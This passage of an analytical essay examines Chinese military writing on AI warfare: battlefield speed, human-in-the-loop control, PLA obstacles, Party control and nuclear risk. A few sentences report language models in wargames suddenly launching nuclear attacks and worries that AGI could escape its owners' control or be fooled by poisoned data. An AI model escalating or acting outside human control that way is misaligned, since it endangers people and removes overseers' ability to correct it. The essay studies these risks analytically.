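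The evidence that official Chinese publications offer for this step is poor. One writer cites a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, where Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of the thirteen drones. The writer calls this a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", though the troops took over machines and didn't change anyone's mind. Another writer cites unnamed media reports that American forces used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007, and that Russia has a "zombie gun".

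### Learning during the war

Writers in the CNA survey mostly treat AI as a way to fight faster. By 2026, some PLA authors were focusing more on how an army improves while it fights. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng set out this idea most fully in a signed article in *PLA Daily* on 12 November 2026, which represents only their own views.

The theory holds that three forces push armies towards AI. The first is technology, since exercises and wars now produce huge amounts of data, computers can process it in real time, and algorithms match or beat people at tasks such as recognising images and planning routes. The second is competition, since the major powers all want to avoid an obvious gap in capability. The third is practical need, since people have become the bottleneck in processing data and a defence that follows a prewritten plan cannot cope with an unmanned swarm, so an army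 needs AI to defeat an enemy's AI.

They argue that in older kinds of war, each side's strength was more or less fixed before the fighting began. AI makes strength a "variable", because a system can collect data in battle, update its algorithms, test them in simulation and return them to the front. In their view, no advantage that an army brings to the war will last. As the war goes on, the strong side gets stronger and the weak side gets weaker, which benefits the side that evolves faster.

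As a hypothetical example, suppose one army starts a war 30 per cent less effective than its enemy but improves by 10 per cent a month, while the enemy improves by 5 per cent. The weaker army draws level during the eighth month and is about 22 per cent ahead after a year. This result depends on improvements continuing to compound at those rates. If progress slows after the easy gains, or the enemy can copy each improvement within a few weeks, the weaker army may never catch up.

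"The strong become stronger" refers to whichever side learns faster within a single war, even if that side began behind. Sheng and his co-authors also say that no advantage fixed in advance can last, which is close to the opposite of predicting a permanent lead.

This version of the theory also suits a different kind of war from the one earlier writers imagined. A surprise attack by hidden drones that wins in a few hours would leave neither side time to learn much. If learning decides the outcome, an army should care more about factories, data links and programmers than about the first strike. The PLA could prepare for both kinds of war, but the two arguments lead to different priorities, and the authors don't say which should come first.

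They expect the change to come in three stages:

1. **Assistance.** AI improves particular tasks while the army keeps its existing structure. The PLA collects data, tests the technology and learns to trust it.
2. **Reconstruction.** Once the use of AI passes a "critical point", the army changes its organisation to suit it, with fewer layers of command and more freedom for units and machines.
3. **Autonomy.** The system perceives, decides, coordinates and improves itself, within rules that people set.

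The rules are meant to reconcile speed with human command. Commanders would decide in advance what machines may attack, when they must stop and how they should cooperate, and thousands of "micro-decision centres" would then act without waiting for orders. People would supervise instead of approving each step, and might eventually leave the decision loop, although they would still write the rules and keep final authority. This preserves the principle of human command but changes what it means, because a commander who wrote a rule last month is responsible for a strike today in a much weaker sense than one who looked at the target and approved it.

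The authors end by warning that AI systems are "black boxes", so an army may not notice an error in time, find its cause or know whom to blame. An enemy could poison the data or mislead the sensors, and in a tightly connected system one failure could spread until the whole system collapsed. Highly autonomous weapons could also make conflict and miscalculation more likely. The authors recommend stability tests before any system enters service, distributed networks, international red lines and an automatic handover to a person whenever a system has low confidence in its answer.

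These are sensible precautions, but an enemy could exploit the automatic handover. It could use decoys, for instance, to lower the system's confidence and force it back to human speed when speed matters most.

Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, set out a more conventional version in *China Military Science* in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that the news site InternetUA reprinted in Ukrainian. Zhu wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data, show the situation in real time, use algorithms to find the best plans and use AI to automate decisions as events unfold. Zhu expects advanced combat power to depend more on the cognitive domain than on the physical one. The articles from 2017 to 2020 already contained all of these ideas, so this one matters mainly because a serving general who runs a technical university now argues for them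 in a leading military journal.

In *PLA Daily* on 26 November 2026, Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin extended the theory beyond the battlefield, arguing that AI should change how the PLA plans its own development. They want the PLA to base judgments on data instead of experience, update its plans constantly instead of fixing them, and replace its many layers of approval with a flatter organisation. These reforms could help an army learn quickly, but they would be hard to carry out in the PLA because its officers have good political reasons to wait for approval.

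### Overtaking on the curve

For China, the most attractive part of the theory is the prospect of overtaking the United States. On 22 October 2017, four days after Xi's report to the Party congress, CCTV News reported Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi's view that military intelligentization was a strategic opportunity for the PLA to "overtake on the curve". The phrase, *wandao chaoche*, comes from motor racing, where a car that cannot pass on the straight may pass on the inside of a bend. Liu then directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, so he had much more standing than an ordinary contributor to *PLA Daily*.

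The argument is that an army's strength depends partly on fighting the kind of war it prepared for. The United States has spent decades and enormous sums on carriers, satellites, networks and precision weapons, and a country that followed the same path would probably remain behind. If AI changes the form of war, some of that investment loses its value. The United States then has a smaller head start, and may be slow to give up the methods that made it strong. Kania described the resulting policy as "leapfrog development", an attempt to gain a decisive edge in technologies where the United States has not yet secured one. The policy was accompanied by a fear that the same change could put the United States a generation ahead.

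A change in the form of war gives the weaker side an opening, but the leader can also make the change first and stay ahead. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany then had a chance to compete on more equal terms and began to build dreadnoughts too, but Britain built more of them and was still ahead in 1914.

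The United States may well do the same with AI. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) agreed that intelligentization gives China a "window of opportunity". But they judged that China could not catch up with the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American restrictions on technology. They expected the PLA to compensate by concentrating on a few areas of combat or combining existing equipment in new tactics.

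Another obstacle to overtaking the United States is that the theory's way of fighting depends on sensor data and on networks that carry it to units able to act on it. These sensors and networks are products of informatized war, with which the United States has longer experience. Clever software can't make up for poor sensors and badly connected units, because it would have little data to work with. That is presumably one reason Xi wants the PLA to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together rather than skip a stage.

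Zhu's article more modestly proposes that China concentrate on breakthroughs in hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, where fairly small investments could bring relatively large strategic gains. These resemble the "trump card" weapons that the PLA has sought since the 1990s to exploit American weaknesses. Such weapons could be very useful to China even if it never became the leader in military AI.

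Cheap AI weapons could also work against the PLA. Several writers in the CNA survey expect them to help weaker countries "even the odds" against stronger ones. China is weaker than the United States but far stronger than Taiwan. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that the writers may also have been thinking of how autonomous weapons could help smaller armies defend themselves against China.

### What recent wars have tested

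The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 gave PLA writers their best example so far. Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that *PLA Daily* called the campaign a "turning point" in April. The newspaper's commentary claimed that AI had for the first time been part of every stage of operations, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, planning and assessing results. It concluded that the war had demonstrated AI's strategic value, and it urged the PLA to concentrate on systems that identify and track targets and predict an enemy's intentions.

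The campaign is decent evidence for the steps on data, fusion and aid to commanders, since a major military used AI for all three in a real war. It is much weaker evidence that AI decides who wins, because the United States and Israel were already far stronger than Iran in the air before they used AI, and it is hard to know how differently the campaign would have gone without it. The campaign also fits badly with the hope of overtaking on the curve, because the stronger side had the better AI and became stronger still. A Chinese officer could reasonably conclude from Iran that the PLA urgently needs AI to avoid falling further behind, rather than to take the lead.

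The war in Ukraine is a better test of cheap drones and of learning in wartime, because neither side could dominate the air. Drones there have done much of what the theory predicts, and have destroyed equipment worth many times their own price. But between 2022 and 2025, each side copied or countered the other's improvements in drones and jamming, often within months, and neither gained a steadily growing advantage. Engineers and soldiers made most of those improvements, rather than algorithms that updated themselves. So far, the war supports the claim that armies must learn quickly, but is evidence against the claim that the advantage from learning keeps growing.

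Large parts of the theory remain forecasts. No army has fought with a command system that improves itself in battle, or with thousands of drones that coordinate without human help, and no two armies with comparable AI have fought each other. Sheng and his co-authors give no dates for their three stages and don't explain how to recognise the "critical point" between the first and the second, so the PLA could still be in the first stage in 2040 without contradicting their theory.

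Other parts of the theory are closer to definitions. One of the few explicit definitions in the CNA survey describes intelligent warfare as the extensive use of AI throughout a military system. By that definition, intelligentized war will arrive as soon as armies use enough AI, whether or not AI helps anyone win. PLA authors often state the change in the form of war as a fact before they argue anything. Xia and Gao do this, and so does *PLA Daily*'s *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) in its opening lines. Another *PLA Daily* article, from October 2026, leaves little room to doubt that a new form of war is coming, because it opens with Friedrich Engels's claim that technical advances almost forcibly change how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

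In a 2020 article in a Peking University journal, two civilian scholars, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, accepted most of the military benefits of AI: it makes individual weapons more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, allows flexible networks that are harder to destroy, and speeds up the OODA loop. Yet they concluded that the result would be informatized war with intelligent units, rather than a new form of war. Their disagreement with the PLA's theorists is largely about what to call these changes, so no battle could settle it. Jia and Wang also expected AI to help preserve the fragile balance between the great powers without upsetting nuclear deterrence.

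The belief that people remain decisive has a similar weakness. One common argument for it is that people will always design and build the machines. That would be true even if machines planned and fought an entire war by themselves, so the argument doesn't help predict what commanders will do.

The claim about learning could become circular in the same way. If analysts decide which side learned faster by looking at who won, the claim is true by definition. To avoid this, they would have to measure learning separately from the outcome, for example by counting the days each army takes to send its units a working countermeasure to a new kind of jamming. The PLA could measure this in its own peacetime exercises.

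## The idea of a battlefield singularity

The PLA's argument about speed implies that if machines keep shortening the time an army needs to see, decide and strike, combat will eventually move too fast for the human mind to follow. Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, called this a battlefield "singularity" in an article published on the website China Military Online on 18 March 2016, whose title translates as "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Kania cites Chen as the source of the idea, and her 2017 report *Battlefield Singularity* made it well known in English. Chen wrote as an individual, and the college trains officers rather than drafting doctrine.

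Chen borrowed the word "singularity", a fashionable term that futurists use for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. That spring, "The singularity arrives", an article in the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*, complained of years of hype about the concept and proposed the stricter test of whether a computer can design a better computer than itself. Once one could, machines would improve explosively and people would no longer be in charge.

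Chen's singularity requires much less than a self-improving computer. Machines only have to be faster than people at combat tasks, and good enough for commanders to trust them. An air-defence computer could meet that standard even if it could do nothing else. The battlefield singularity is therefore an extreme version of the middle claim, that AI changes how wars are won. The self-improving computer is closer to what the strong claim needs, and Chen's article is not evidence that the PLA expects one.

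### What AlphaGo changed

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had finished beating Lee Sedol at Go, four games to one, three days before Chen's article appeared. Two of China's most famous players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had predicted an easy win for Lee. The PLA reacted quickly, and by 2 April *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defence University and the National University of Defense Technology.

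In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke too, at Wuzhen in eastern China. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that censors banned websites from streaming the match live, perhaps because Google was a sensitive subject. Within weeks, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked in *PLA Daily* whether AI could replace commanders, comparing the board to a battlefield and the player to a general. In *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, Zhu Qichao (2017) took the win as a sign that AI would be central to the next industrial revolution, and asked what that meant for defence.

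The comparison with war has limits. Go players see the whole board, take turns and obey the same rules, and AlphaGo could practise by playing against itself. An army sees only part of the battlefield, and its enemy can lie. AlphaGo also had the same time limits as its opponents and won by finding better moves, including some that Ke said would never occur between two people. The matches were therefore evidence about machine judgment, not about speed, which is what the singularity idea concerns. They still matter to that idea because nobody would hand a battle to a fast machine without trusting its decisions, and AlphaGo made it easier to believe that such a machine might decide well.

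AlphaGo amplified an existing interest. Pang Hongliang of the National Defence University had been writing about this kind of war since the early 2000s, and he announced the dawn of an "intelligentized" military revolution in *PLA Daily* six weeks before the Lee match. The most authoritative text Kania cites from the months after the match was fairly restrained. In August 2016, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote of AI's "tremendous potential" in command, planning and decision support, a much more limited role than replacing the commander.

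### Why speed squeezes people out

According to PLA Daily (2021), the decision cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where the same drone could find and attack a target, the cycle was close to real time. These figures probably describe the time needed to hit a fleeting target, since the Gulf War took more than three days to plan, but they still fairly represent the trend that worries PLA writers.

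A made-up example shows why the trend puts pressure on human control. Suppose a decision cycle takes ten minutes. Finding the target, identifying it and choosing a weapon take eight, and an officer's approval of the strike takes two. Skipping approval would save a fifth of the time, but most commanders would think the check worth the delay.

Now suppose that AI cuts the first eight minutes to ten seconds. The officer's approval still takes 120 seconds, which is now about 92 per cent of the 130-second cycle. An enemy with the same software and no approval step would need only ten seconds per cycle, so it could complete 13 cycles while the first army completes one. A commander who is losing will be tempted to remove the approval step too.

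The temptation to remove human approval depends heavily on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If the weapon is a missile that needs ten minutes to reach its target, the whole cycle lasts 730 seconds and approval takes only 16 per cent of it. The temptation is therefore greatest in jamming, cyber attacks and last-minute missile defence, and Kania notes that some air and missile defences are already highly automated. It is much weaker for a decision such as whether to land troops on Taiwan, which a leader could consider for weeks. Combat could thus pass the "singularity" in only some tasks.

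Some PLA writers have warned that this could lead to escalation, a worry absent from the CNA survey of the same period. In May 2020, the PLA's main newspaper published an article that described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each great power adopts unreliable systems because it fears falling behind (PLA Daily, 2020). The article warned that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level from tactics to strategy. On a fully automated battlefield, AI might pick out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as the fighting began. An enemy with so little time to respond would be more inclined to strike first, and a misjudgment could be catastrophic.

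### What is left for commanders

PLA writers have adopted English terms for the roles people can have in controlling machines. An officer who approves each action is "in the loop", and one who watches the machine and can stop it is "on the loop". People are "out of the loop" if they set the goals and limits beforehand and the machine then acts without them. Chinese engineers were already distinguishing between "in" and "on" the loop by 2010, in research on controlling drones.

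Human supervision provides less control than it seems to. In the example above, the machine would fire after ten seconds, and the supervisor could stop the attack only while the missile was in flight. If the weapon were a jammer, a supervisor "on the loop" would in practice be out of the loop, because there would be no time to intervene.

Chen expected commanders to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. As Kania describes the forecast, they would keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision, and intelligent machines would do most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded. Sheng and his co-authors think people may eventually leave the loop altogether. Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, who reviewed the Chinese debate in 2020, found that PLA writers expected unmanned systems to fight at the front while people directed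 campaigns from the rear.

Their recommendations are usually more conservative. In a *PLA Daily* article of 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng start from nearly the same premise as Chen, that a commander's judgment gets worse once information exceeds what the brain can process. But they conclude that machines should do the calculation and people should judge strategy and values. Another *PLA Daily* article, from 3 December, calls human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war.

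The writers tend to expect that people will no longer make individual decisions, but to recommend that people keep the final say. These positions are compatible if the final say means authority over rules and objectives, but not if it means approving each strike. Approving each strike may also give people less control than it appears to. A *PLA Daily* article of 5 November 2026 argues that AI hides uncertainty in every link of the chain instead of removing it from command. An officer with two minutes to approve a strike may therefore see a clear picture of the target without seeing the guesses behind it.

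Kania describes the PLA as a centralised military whose senior officers distrust their subordinates and sometimes bypass several levels of command to direct units themselves. Such officers might welcome software that lets them depend less on people, or they might be as unwilling to delegate decisions to a machine as to a subordinate. The Party also has political reasons to be careful with AI. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party, which one of them called "corrupt and incompetent".

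### Rong and Hu on war and AGI

The PLA's most interesting public discussion of much more advanced AI appeared in *PLA Daily* on 21 January 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, who work at the National Defence University, wrote it. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. Kania adds that he did AI research as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s. Rong and Hu discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI on a par with human intelligence. They use the English abbreviation, so they probably don't just mean AI with many uses.

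Rong and Hu report a common view that today's large models merely improve existing weapons, just as cyber weapons mattered less than many countries had hoped. They think AGI, by contrast, would react faster and have more knowledge than any person and, above all, would speed up science and technology. Autonomous weapons would become better at attacking and harder to defend against. Rong and Hu expect AGI to disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

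Rong and Hu don't expect AGI to end war. According to one theory, wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will, so better predictions should mean fewer wars. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many such mistakes, but they argue that it would also be opaque and unpredictable, and might make leaders overconfident. They add that if attacking becomes easier than defending, striking first may be the best defence.

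Rong and Hu are also unsure whether AGI would be the ultimate deterrent. It would frighten the enemy much less if people refused to let it fire weapons, but letting it do so would mean that machines decide who lives and dies. They mention wargame research in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and they cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They insist that AI must stay under human control but do not explain how.

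They think the essence of war would survive. War would still be a way to force an enemy to submit, even if machines did the fighting or propaganda broke the enemy's will without bloodshed. It would also still depend on "human nature", meaning culture, history, behaviour and values, which they doubt a machine could fully reproduce. This part of the article is close to orthodox PLA teaching about people and war, so it is weaker evidence of what the authors think than the less comfortable passages on control.

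Rong and Hu never claim that the first country to build AGI would dominate, although some passages point that way. They expect AGI to accelerate science, say that a much weaker side might get no chance to act, and end by urging the PLA to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. But they also think that AGI would spread more easily than nuclear weapons, that countries would rush it into service before it was ready, and that its owners might be unable to control it. Easy spread and uncertain control would make AGI a poor basis for permanent superiority. The article is therefore strong evidence for the middle claim, and it shows that at least two senior PLA academics had considered some elements of the strong one.

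A much less reflective article, published in *PLA Daily* on 25 November 2026, comes closer to predicting a lasting lead. In it, Zhang Xicheng compared preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first. Zhang warned that in fields such as unmanned combat and quantum information, an army that is even slightly slow will hardly get another chance to overtake its rivals. But Zhang urges haste without arguing for this claim, and spends most of the article on outdated habits, disconnected data and unrealistic training.

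### A bigger idea in English than in Chinese

Kania attributed the idea of a singularity to "certain PLA thinkers", but the footnotes to the 2017 report and to Kania's article in *The Strategy Bridge* from the same year cite only Chen for it. Other officers may well have agreed, but this is weak evidence for a view that many readers came to associate with the whole PLA. Kania also doubted in the report that the PLA would soon move to full autonomy, but that caveat was much less memorable than the title.

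Popular accounts went further. The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* said that humans are "almost obsolete" in China's vision. Its evidence was an article published in several Chinese government journals.

The idea was not unique to China. In July 2017 the retired American general John Allen and the businessman Amir Husain published an article on "hyperwar", their name for war at machine speed. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Kania's report, later described a "singularity" in warfare as a general possibility. In his *Hyperwar*, AI changes tactics until people can't keep up. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023), a paper in a US Marine Corps journal, describes the same shift from humans in the loop to humans on the loop.

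Nobody seems to have published a count of how often PLA writers have used the phrase "battlefield singularity" since 2017, but it is missing from several articles where it would fit naturally. Sheng and his co-authors don't use it, and neither do Rong and Hu, although they discuss whether people could control a superior machine. PLA writers clearly still worry that humans will be too slow, even when they don't use the phrase.

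No published PLA doctrine is known to have adopted the battlefield singularity. The National Defence University's textbook and Xi's orders endorse intelligentized warfare, a much broader idea compatible with human approval of every strike. Intelligentized warfare had not fully replaced the older model of informatized warfare by the end of 2024, when Chai and Hsieh wrote that the PLA "may" change its strategic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. Classified doctrine could go further, but an army that expected to remove people from its decisions would have to write rules for when its machines may fire, then test those rules in exercises.

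## Chinese officers and scholars who doubt that AI will decide wars

The Chinese argument against relying on technology to win wars goes back to Mao Zedong. By May 1938 a better-armed Japanese army had overrun much of eastern China, and some Chinese thought the war was already lost. Mao replied in a series of lectures, *On Protracted War*, that weapons are important but people decide wars. China could not match Japan's tanks and aircraft, but it had far more people and land, and he argued that it could outlast Japan if its people kept fighting. The idea that people decide wars suited a weak army, and the Party has taught it ever since.

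Chinese writers soon applied it to AI. In November 2017, six weeks after Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, Zhang Fengpo published an article whose title says that military AI must emphasize the role of people. Hsieh Yu-lin cited it in a 2020 survey of PLA thinking for Taiwan's air force journal. Wang Ronghui, formerly of the PLA's Academy of Armored Forces Engineering, accepts that people and machines fight more efficiently together. But Wang thinks that winning also takes initiative, thought and creativity, and that people are better at these, according to *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. The *PLA Daily* article of 3 December 2026 that called human wisdom irreplaceable gave similar reasons, along with the familiar one that people bear the final responsibility.

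Responsibility is a good reason to keep people in charge, but an army whose commanders are accountable for every decision can still lose to one whose commanders aren't. Wang's point about creativity does concern who wins, but it depends on what machines can do at the time, and AlphaGo was already surprising the world's best Go players a decade ago.

The doubters have a better argument when they point out that an enemy can deceive AI. In April 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* warned officers against trusting data alone, using the Normandy landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies sent twice as many scouting aircraft to the Calais area as to Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. Anyone who relied on those numbers would have expected the landing at Calais. A machine trained to predict attacks from such patterns would have made the same mistake, even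 while working as designed.

But the trick fooled people on the German side, including Field Marshal Rommel, so the example is a better reason to distrust data than to trust commanders. The writer recommends collecting data from many sources and checking it repeatedly, which machines could help with.

### The 2024 study of obstacles

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, provides the most detailed evidence of Chinese doubts. Bresnick searched a large Chinese database of academic journals for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". Bresnick read the 130 relevant articles in full, and 59 of them discussed obstacles to military AI. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics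 at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 were by authors or teams with other or unstated affiliations.

These officers and scholars still generally expect AI to improve surveillance, command and precision strikes, and they tend to think it could help the PLA overtake the American military. But most of them believe that the United States is ahead. One team at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", though Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement. The table lists the main obstacles.

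| Obstacle | Complaints | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Too little combat data; some records only on paper; poor sharing between services | Simulation; algorithms that learn from small samples; help from commercial firms |
| **Networks** | Enemies could paralyse networks, alter data or take over systems | Networks that survive damage; no automatic trust for any user or device |
| **Sensors** | Quality well below the best foreign products; weak performance underwater | State support for the industry; large numbers of sensors to make up for quality |
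| **Communications** | Too little capacity for drone video; delays; jamming; very limited links underwater | 5G; networks that reorganise themselves; more autonomy for machines |
| **Standards** | Separate development of systems that then fit together badly | Shared data formats, open designs and interchangeable parts |
| **Testing** | Too many possible situations to test; high costs; dangerous trials | Standard test data; simulation; special test sites |
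| **Trust** | Systems that are hard to explain, predict or control, and easy to fool | Restrictions and caution in military use |

Getting good training data may be the hardest problem. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so the PLA has almost no recent combat data of its own. It can record exercises, but these are smaller and less intense than war, and a system that works in an exercise may fail in battle. Even a war would not solve the problem at once, because confusion and enemy deception would often leave people unsure what a sensor had recorded, and so unable to label the data reliably for training.

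Overcoming one obstacle can make another worse. An autonomous drone depends less on a radio link that the enemy may jam, but it is harder to test and trust because nobody can correct it when the link fails.

Small failures also compound. If a sensor, a radio link, a database, an algorithm and a weapon each work nine times out of ten and fail independently, all five will work together only about 59 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to test a drone alone and then again in a swarm, as some of the Chinese authors recommend.

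The study cannot show how common these doubts are. Bresnick concentrated on the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and six of the seven pairs of search terms concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. The sample therefore probably contains a higher share of worried authors than a broader search would have found. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, which is sensible because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, but an engineer who recommends better sensors may just want money to build them. The American military faces many of the same problems, although Bresnick thinks data, sensors, standards and testing may be particularly difficult for China.

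### What has changed since 2022

Nearly all of the 59 articles predate ChatGPT. Some argued that AI could not understand abstract concepts, reason for itself or make decisions, which would be a poor description of the best models of 2026. But better models don't restore a jammed radio link or give the PLA the combat data it lacks.

Progress on the other obstacles has been uneven. An April 2023 article in *PLA Daily* described unmanned platforms as not very intelligent or autonomous. Their developers had worked separately from the makers of crewed vehicles and aircraft, so their standards and performance did not match. A year later the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, which gave one organisation responsibility for part of the problem.

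By 2026 the PLA was starting to use AI in training. In October, reporters from *PLA Daily* watched a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's missiles, practise against an intruding drone. The brigade's new system copies the positions of real troops and equipment into a virtual battlefield, where they face an enemy controlled by AI. When the crews failed to jam the drone, they had to aim a weapon at it as it closed from five kilometres to one. Soldiers had complained that the old simulator felt like a video game. The new system also measures which crews react slowly, something instructors used to judge partly by impression.

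Such systems produce some of the data the PLA lacks. They do less to ease the fear that a real war will be different, because an artificial enemy learns from what its designers give it. The report was also publicity for the brigade, and the reporters mention no faults in the new system.

Chang Chih-wei, writing in Taiwan's naval journal in 2026, describes two AI decision systems used in PLA wargaming, one with a name that means "prophet". Chang warns that they can fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture and so expose forces that Taiwan is trying to hide. Chang wants Taiwan to respond by contaminating the PLA's data and tricking its algorithms, which some of Bresnick's authors feared.

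The PLA has even made some progress with record-keeping. On 4 December 2026 it finished its first contest for algorithms to manage units' equipment, *PLA Daily* reported the next day. This is a modest sign of change, since a contest can produce good software that no unit ever uses.

Several of the old complaints persist. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) still lists bias, unreliability and shortages of trustworthy data and talent as significant obstacles to using AI in command, which PLA researchers themselves consider a distant prospect. In November 2026 Zhang Xicheng, who insisted that the PLA must hurry, wrote that the most advanced equipment is only a "technological ornament" if its data doesn't flow and the unit lacks skilled people.

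### Technology without organization

"Military Rules Before Algorithms" (title translated from Chinese), published in *PLA Daily* on 1 October 2026, argues that a technical lead does not automatically become fighting power. It says that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology. The article accepts that AI has become a strategic high ground in the rivalry between great powers and that intelligentized war is beginning to appear.

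In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. The Germans put most of their tanks into fast divisions with radios, infantry and artillery, and supported them from the air. France surrendered within seven weeks. If AI is like the tank in this respect, an army with slightly worse algorithms but much better organization could win.

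Nuclear weapons fit the argument less well. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities in August 1945 with a handful of bombers and without greatly changing how it organised its forces. Later nuclear forces needed elaborate command systems and doctrines, but the first bombs had already transformed war. A very advanced AI might resemble the bomb more than the tank, especially if it could help redesign the army that used it. Even then, the resemblance alone would not be enough to support the strong claim, because the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

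The argument about organization is uncomfortable for the PLA because reorganizing an army is harder than buying software. The Takshashila Institution finds that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut for an army that lacks combat experience and mature doctrine. Relying on AI in this way could hide deeper weaknesses in training, campaign planning and cooperation between the services, and giving each service its own AI may only make them fail faster if they can't cooperate without it.

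### Whether AI would weaken the Party's control

The Party has political reasons to put rules before algorithms. In the PLA, commanders share authority with political commissars, and Party committees make the major decisions collectively. Committees cannot meet fast enough to make decisions that are needed within seconds, and the political education that commissars give to troops does not work on a neural network. Nouwens counts political risk among the significant obstacles to using AI in command.

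Speed alone is probably a smaller threat to Party control than it seems. PLA commanders may already act without the Party committee in an emergency and report to it afterwards. An air-defence battery that fires automatically weakens that control no more than a captain who gives the same order. A system that plans campaigns or rates the reliability of reports is a greater threat. If only a few engineers understand it, the committee will approve plans it can't judge, and the engineers will have influence that nobody meant to give them.

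Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists in the PLA's senior ranks, the leadership could also turn to AI in command as a way around disloyal officers. The appeal is easy to understand after purges that left the Central Military Commission with two members. Software would not pose the same risk of bribery, favoritism or plots against the chairman, and it could help headquarters check whether units are reporting truthfully.

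But officers would still buy the system, maintain it and supply its data. Suspected corruption in weapons procurement was partly behind the recent purges, and AI is bought through the same procurement system. Officers who exaggerate their unit's readiness to a general could also exaggerate it in the data they supply. A central system would also give a plotter or a foreign hacker one target instead of dozens. AI would therefore shift the problem of loyalty from many commanders to a smaller group of programmers and technicians. Xi might well prefer that, since a small group is easier to watch.

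Both arguments could be right, because they mostly concern different kinds of AI. A leader who fears disloyalty should want AI that watches units and reports to the top, but should be wary of weapons that keep acting when they are out of contact. That wariness would be a problem for the theory of Sheng Fei and his co-authors, which relies on thousands of small units deciding for themselves. Public sources can't show which way Xi leans, and no serving general could safely publish an article arguing that software is more loyal than his fellow officers.

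### Accidents, escalation and nuclear weapons

Most of the writers Bresnick cites think that AI and other new technologies could destabilize relations between nuclear powers. They worry that opaque or unreliable systems might kill civilians, fire on their own side or raise false alarms, and that commanders might trust a machine's advice too readily. An army may also not know whether an enemy is already inside its networks, and in a crisis it could mistake a malfunction for an attack, or the reverse.

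A 2020 article in *PLA Daily* added that AI systems that are reliable separately may cause accidents when they operate on the same battlefield, because each makes the environment more complicated for the others. Testing one system at a time would miss this problem. Rivals' systems would interact for the first time in a crisis or a war, since neither side would lend its own to the other for testing.

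Some of the Chinese writers Bresnick cites are particularly worried about nuclear command. They warn against using algorithms that nobody can explain in nuclear command or early-warning systems, and they fear that cyber or autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and the networks that control them. Other Chinese scholars are less worried. Jia and Wang, for example, expected AI to strengthen conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear deterrence. That seems less likely if American AI can help find China's mobile missiles, as Chinese military researchers fear, because nuclear deterrence depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike.

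Xi and President Joe Biden took up this concern when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed on the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China had never made this statement about nuclear weapons before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to follow them.

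The statement is weaker evidence of Chinese alarm than it may appear. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that it did not arise from any concern that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. Xi also gave up little by agreeing to it, because he insists on personal control of the army and was never likely to let a machine start a nuclear war.

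It also covers only the decision itself. A president could make that decision and still depend on software that detects missiles, estimates where they will land and recommends a response. American defence officials believe that China is moving towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to think. If the warning were false, human control would help only if someone had time to question the software and was willing to do so.

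### The enthusiasts' reply

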